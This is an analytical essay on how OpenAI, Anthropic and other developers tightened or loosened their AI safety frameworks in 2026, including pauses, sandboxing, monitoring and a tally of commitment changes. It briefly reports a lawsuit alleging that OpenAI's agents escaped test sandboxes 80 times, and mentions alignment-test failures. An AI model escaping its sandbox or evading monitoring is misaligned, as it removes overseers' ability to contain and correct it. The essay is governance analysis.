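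OpenAI did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to breach. On the same day, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company, alleging that its AI agents had broken out of test environments at least 80 times. The state is asking a court to order safeguards. If the court does so, OpenAI could no longer drop those measures at will.

### New commitments and old ones taking effect

A company can change its behaviour because it has made a new commitment or because an old one has taken effect. In the second case its rules stay the same, so not everything OpenAI did in 2026 was necessarily a tightening.

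Much of what OpenAI did with Astra falls under an old commitment. Version 2 of its framework requires safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level, as well as for those that already have. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) accordingly described the slowdown as required by the framework.

| Measure in 2026 | What version 2 already required | What was new |
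|---|---|---|
| Safeguards while developing Astra | Safeguards for models at, or forecast to reach, the Critical level | The specific controls, and a start while OpenAI could only say it "cannot rule out" that level |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | A halt if OpenAI had not specified Critical safeguards | A pause that followed an incident not involving Astra |
| Hold on the largest run | Probably safeguards before continuing, since the run was for future versions of Astra | Stricter requirements for the training environment |
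| Isolation | Security controls for High and Critical models | Stronger sandboxes for all work that executes code written by models |
| Monitoring | For models rated High for cybersecurity, protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Compulsory monitoring in reinforcement learning, and in evaluations with tools, for models at Sol's level or above |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Sufficient safeguards before release | A decision based on specific failures in alignment tests, for which the framework sets no pass mark |
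| Practices of 18 November | Safety Advisory Group review before covered deployments, including some internal agents | A safety review before each move to a new stage |

The new isolation and monitoring rules tighten OpenAI's practice. They cover more models, apply earlier and use some of the company's compute. OpenAI applied the safeguards on Astra mostly because an old commitment took effect, although it acted on weaker evidence than that commitment strictly required.

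The Astra case is still important. Comparing two versions of a framework can show that a company has promised more, but not whether it will keep the promise when doing so is expensive. Astra was the first test of OpenAI's Critical threshold, and OpenAI slowed its own work. According to The Next Web, this may have been the first time a leading AI company had slowed one of its models because of cyber risk.

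OpenAI arguably did not fully comply. The framework requires a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards at a Critical standard, but in August the company paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could reply that it had specified those controls on 7 August and was not yet sure Astra had reached the threshold. Both points are reasonable, but version 2 does not define a Critical standard in advance, so OpenAI had to decide what would satisfy its own rule while developing the model.

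In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the highest level. It had not done so when it designated Astra as Critical. This did not break a firm promise, because "expect to" is weaker than "will" on Zhu's scale of obligation.

As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework it promised on 18 August. In September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", which falls short of a commitment. The November publication describes what the company does but does not replace the Preparedness Framework, so the monitoring and isolation rules are still not part of that framework. OpenAI also decides whether a model passes each review,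 and it reorganised its preparedness staff only this summer.

### Anthropic's restricted releases and its pause

Anthropic's most visible delays in 2026 were to public access. In April, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability, and asked them to use it to secure their software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

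Anthropic divided access again in September, launching Claude Fable 5.1 but reserving Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require these restrictions, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. In February, two months before it restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic had dropped its promise to consider such restrictions. The Frontier Compliance Framework does cover cyber offence, so Anthropic may have had obligations under it, but the company gave the model's abilities as its reason for the restrictions.

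On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In August, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). By the time it announced the pause, it had determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

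Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy permits such a pause but does not require it. It obliges the company to delay a model only under narrow conditions, which depend on Anthropic's lead over competitors or on those competitors' safeguards. Amodei presented Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and wrote that the company hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, Anthropic can resume general releases without changing its policy or explaining which condition it has met.

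The pause also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in February against pausing while its rivals continue. The two are partly compatible because Anthropic has paused general releases, whereas its argument was mainly about development. A company that withholds its models from the public loses sales, but it can continue its research and remain at the frontier.

For the same reason, the pause keeps new abilities away from criminals who might misuse a public product, but it does not by itself limit how Anthropic's employees use the same models to speed up AI research, or what a misaligned model could do on the company's own systems. OpenAI's summer pauses lasted only weeks, but they applied inside the company, where the Hugging Face incident had begun.

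The cost to Anthropic may become easier to estimate. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gave no figures for these losses in that passage. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the pause, and listed companies have to report their revenue regularly. Investors will be able to see whether growth slows during the pause, although competitors' launches and limits on computing power could also slow it.

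## Whether tightenings fall where they are cheap

Anthropic paused general releases of its most advanced models in November 2026, though its policy did not require it to. In February of that year, it had dropped a written commitment to pause if it could not keep catastrophic risk acceptable. One cynical explanation is that developers tighten commitments when this costs them little and loosen them when keeping them becomes expensive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, made a similar claim about the February revision in a post that thezvi quotes. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promise an expensive safety measure for later "renege as soon as the bill comes due".

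The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can judge what a commitment costs, and whether it binds, without looking at which way it changed.
2. Most tightenings cost the developer little.
3. Most loosenings affect commitments that bind.
4. No innocent explanation fits the pattern as well.

The argument needs the first premise because it would otherwise be circular: one could call a commitment burdensome simply because the company dropped it. It needs the fourth premise because a well-meaning company might produce the same pattern.

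### Judging cost and bindingness

The burden of a change is how much more its stricter wording requires of the developer than its weaker wording, whichever came first. The burden is high if the stricter wording could make the developer delay or withhold a model, turn away customers, or use about 5% or more of its staff or computing power. It is low if the stricter wording mainly requires documents, meetings or tests that the developer already runs. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but it puts Anthropic's ASL-3 security work (5.2% of staff) and OpenAI's monitoring (about 20% of the inference it covers) in the high-burden group.

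A commitment binds if, within a year of the revision, the stricter wording would have forced the developer to do something that it would not otherwise have done and that no law required.

A commitment that is hard to keep doesn't always bind. For example, a rule against releasing dangerous models has no effect until a model is dangerous enough to trigger it. Microsoft's promise to hold discussions every six months did bind, even though it was easy to keep.

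A researcher could show coders both wordings in random order, with the revision date, and hide which came first, so that the direction of the change doesn't influence their judgements. The classification below did not use this method. A question mark means a reasonable reader could reverse the judgement.

| Change | Direction | Cost of stricter wording | Did it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: protection against misalignment from the High level for cybersecurity | Tightened | High | Yes? |
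| Google DeepMind, September 2025: threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightened | High? | No? |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: review before large-scale internal use of some models | Tightened | High? | No? |
| Anthropic, March 2026: more ways for staff to report breaches | Tightened | Low | No |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: SL2+ security for misuse risks | Tightened | Low? | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Trust can require external review | Tightened | Low | No |
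| xAI, June 2026: documented security goal | Tightened | Low | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them | Loosened | High | No? |
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Loosened | High | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: AI must already have accelerated research to cross the threshold | Loosened | High? | No? |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no unilateral pause | Loosened | High | Yes |
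| Microsoft, February 2026: yearly discussions | Loosened | Low | Yes |
| Meta, April 2026: may release high-risk models with safeguards | Loosened | High | No? |
| xAI, June 2026: no pass mark for honesty | Loosened | High? | Yes? |

Twelve of the 28 judgements are disputed. For example, Google DeepMind's two rules from September 2025 require a safety case, which takes little effort unless the model fails the review. xAI's pass mark could have blocked a release, but xAI had already released one model that failed it.

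The next table shows how many of the seven tightenings and seven loosenings were burdensome or binding, and how much the counts would change if every disputed case were resolved the same way.

| | Best judgement | Disputed cases all favour the hypothesis | Disputed cases all count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly tightenings | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Costly loosenings | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Binding tightenings | 1 | 0 | 3 |
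| Binding loosenings | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The pattern fits on the best judgement of the cases, but the difference between tightenings and loosenings disappears if every disputed case counts against the hypothesis. Bindingness is less certain than cost, because outsiders rarely know how close a company's models are to a threshold. When Meta changed its rule, for example, it may have had a high-risk model almost ready for release, or nothing close. The first premise therefore holds fairly well for cost, which depends mostly on the text, but only partly for bindingness.

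The choice of cases probably favours the hypothesis too, because these are well-known changes and people notice a loosening more when the commitment was about to matter. The table also omits commitments that stayed the same. OpenAI's rule for Critical models was both burdensome and binding in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI slowed its own training without rewriting the rule first.

### A larger test

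Zhu's data would support a larger test. He sorted 710 commitments into nine categories and released a coding sheet with the text, category and outcome of each. If developers mainly loosen burdensome commitments, loosenings should be more common among changes to commitments about security and the consequences of test results than among changes to commitments about disclosure.

Zhu's paper reports how often developers' accounts failed to identify changes in each category, but not whether those changes were tightenings or loosenings. Nobody appears to have published the comparison, so the hypothesis hasn't been tested this way.

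The test would also be rough, because a yearly meeting and a board veto both count as governance, although the veto is far more burdensome for a developer. A better version would have coders rate the burden of each change without knowing whether it tightened or loosened a commitment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in two steps. Version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu scored this as a weakening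 and found no mention of it in Anthropic's account of the revision.

The later 2.x versions of Anthropic's policy still had strict fallbacks. If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, Anthropic would pause training of any model at least as capable until it was. They also provided for deleting model weights. Version 3.0 removed both provisions, along with the general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

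The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

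Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed the default for its safeguards. GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new policy puts Anthropic's commitments related to competitors in an appendix.

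The default matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. Suppose it has a dangerous model, lacks the safeguards for it, and has no reliable information about competitors. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to stop because it couldn't show that the exception applied, whereas version 3.0 would let it continue because it couldn't show that it had a clear lead.

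The same revision added a tightening that depends on cost. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at comparable cost. GovAI welcomed this as support for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the overhaul:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. It could not prove that a model had crossed one, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies to act.
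- US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and against regulation.
- The safeguards for more capable models were "very hard to meet unilaterally".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

Anthropic was open about the role of cost. It said it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place at "reasonable costs", and it kept them. It warned that the costs might not be reasonable at higher levels, and chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It had considered making those levels easy to meet by how it defined them, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

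Anthropic's biggest loosening fits the third premise. In November, nine months after the revision, the company determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.2 had called for protection against theft by states at a similar threshold.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic announced the change before it needed to break the old policy. But he thinks Anthropic still broke promises that people had relied on, and that this made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments.

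Some of his evidence comes from Anthropic's employees. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, once told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy restricted what the company could do.

After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, wrote that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement.

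Holden Karnofsky defends the revision in his post *responsible scaling policy v3*. Commenters there argued over an earlier piece of his, which described if-then commitments as including delays to AI development "if needed". One commenter thought it would be odd if this had an unstated exception for cases where competitors carried on. But his earlier piece also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce universally.

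Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to change the policy but still blames it for breaking a promise. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks people should hold Anthropic to account for having made it.

The dispute matters here because a company can benefit from a promise long before the promise becomes hard to keep. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from the promise while it was easy to keep and withdrew it when it was about to become hard.

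Thomas disputes parts of this. He agrees the policy played some role in recruitment, but thinks the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more. He also says the voluntary commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that they could work.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions:

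1. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The clause resembles the exception in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released a system. Anthropic could have used its exception when a rival was about to pass a threshold. But unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to campaign for regulation if it lowered its safeguards.

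The third condition may give less protection than it seems to. Once one dangerous model is available without safeguards, each further model may add little risk. Suppose three developers with similar clauses respond to the same careless rival. Each could honestly conclude that its own adjustment makes little difference, yet the public would face four weakly protected models instead of one. The fourth condition limits the damage if it means staying more protective than the rival, but a company could meet it by being only slightly more protective.

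OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, although it may have had a chance to. In October 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own Mythos at exploiting software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). If GLM-5.3 lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI could have begun to argue that the risk landscape had changed. Instead, it added safeguards that autumn. The clause loosened a potentially burdensome commitment, but there is no public sign that it has weakened any safeguard so far.

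### Explanations that do not assume bad faith

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted the loosening in July 2024, writing that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They reasoned that the investors and computing providers who fund frontier models would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns, so even a company founded for safety would have to maximise profits to stay at the frontier.

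A successful prediction supports the hypothesis, but less strongly if other explanations would have predicted the same thing, as three of them might have.

**Companies learn from applying their commitments.** A company has little reason to examine a commitment that has never applied. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presents the October 2024 revision, which lengthened the interval between evaluations, as a chance to learn from the policy's first year.

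This explains why developers revise commitments when they bind, but not why they usually loosen them. Experience should also show that some commitments are too weak. OpenAI learned this from the Hugging Face incident, but so far it has tightened only its practices, not its framework. Anthropic wrote its loosening, a longer interval between evaluations, into its policy. Two cases prove little, but if developers often write loosenings into their frameworks and tighten only their practices, the frameworks will reflect the lessons that favour loosening more than those that favour tightening.

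Karnofsky argues that the first commitments were badly designed because they started from what would make risk low and paid too little attention to what a company could achieve. He says he felt pressure under the old policy to declare that models were below its thresholds. He also worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew effort away from more ordinary security weaknesses.

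The timing gives his account some support. Thomas says that staff could see early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic adopted the new one, so the company did not improvise the change at the last minute. But Karnofsky also wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, so they could anticipate the burden this would bring.

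Karnofsky partly agrees with the cynics about what developers will do. He wants developers to reduce risk as much as possible for a given commercial cost, because he expects expensive measures with modest benefits to cause a backlash against safety work. A company that followed this advice would adopt cheap measures and drop expensive ones that achieve little. He and his critics disagree about whether the measures Anthropic dropped were worth their cost, which can't be settled by counting changes.

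Mowshowitz thinks Karnofsky underrates what the old commitments achieved. He argues that the prospect of having to stop gave Anthropic a strong reason to invest in safeguards, and that embarrassment over a missed goal is a weaker one. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the policy as a set of hard commitments. Mowshowitz replies that public anger over broken commitments was how the policy was supposed to work. Karnofsky also argues that governments find it easier to require what companies have already committed to. Mowshowitz responds that, if so, dropping commitments makes strict laws less likely.

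Chris Painter of METR raised another problem with the new approach. He warned that without fixed thresholds that could halt development, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

**Some measures need the whole industry.** RAND's highest security level, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies. GovAI also finds the argument about competitors convincing. It compares three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

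- It could have kept the promise and actually paused, falling behind its rivals.
- It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added.
- It could have dropped the promise, explained why, and added other measures.

GovAI prefers the third.

This explanation works well for security against states, but poorly for the insiders that Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 and for Microsoft's review interval, because a company can control staff access and schedule reviews without its rivals' cooperation.

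If competition is the real obstacle, a company should also press for rules that bind everyone. In the spring, GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less of this than it should have, given its own argument. In September, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, but President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" two days later. Political opposition was therefore a real obstacle, although the White House signed a voluntary accord with AI companies later that month.

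No single explanation covers every loosening in the table, but together the explanations cover most. The fourth premise is therefore unproven. The record is consistent with companies avoiding burdensome promises out of self-interest or because they believe those promises do little good.

### Costly choices that Anthropic made anyway

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including version 3.0 of its policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which he said had no binding rules on internal use. Amodei replied on 21 October 2026 in a long post on X, listing nine decisions that he says cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply.

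| Decision on Amodei's list | Standing commitment? |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 | Yes, but in law |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Yes, in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Detailed reports on its models | Yes, Risk Reports in the same policy |
| Delaying general release of Mythos-class models | No |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | A sales policy, outside the safety framework |
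| Supporting export controls | No, a political position |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | No |
| Its dispute with the US Department of War | No |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | No, a donation |

Two of the nine decisions are commitments in Anthropic's safety policy, and a third concerns a law that also binds its largest competitors. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

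Anthropic's biological safeguards are the best counterexample to the hypothesis. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict they are and that competitors use this strictness as a selling point against Anthropic. If so, the company loses customers because of the safeguards, yet it kept its written commitment to maintain them when it dropped other commitments.

The Mythos delay, from February to June, also set Anthropic back, but the company had not committed to it. Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

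He defended the looser policy by saying that Anthropic needs flexibility. A company could want flexibility and still be willing to make expensive choices, because it can estimate the cost of one delay but not of a promise that may apply in unforeseen circumstances. But a company that expected to abandon safety measures later would also want flexibility, so the preference alone is weak evidence of its intentions.

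The measures Amodei announced on 30 November go further than the pause on general releases because they also slow development. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and this period could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

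Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes Anthropic's training delay as experimental and says the company wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Its voluntary delay is therefore between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants governments to impose. This is consistent both with the view that a company is limited in what it can do alone while its rivals continue and with the view that companies volunteer for the less burdensome part.

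When thezvi criticised version 3.0 in April, he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay may be too short to count, but it is closer than he expected the company to come. Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes neither the delay nor the 14-day wait. If the company writes the wait into its next version while it is already slowing research, that will be a counterexample to the hypothesis that developers avoid costly tightenings.
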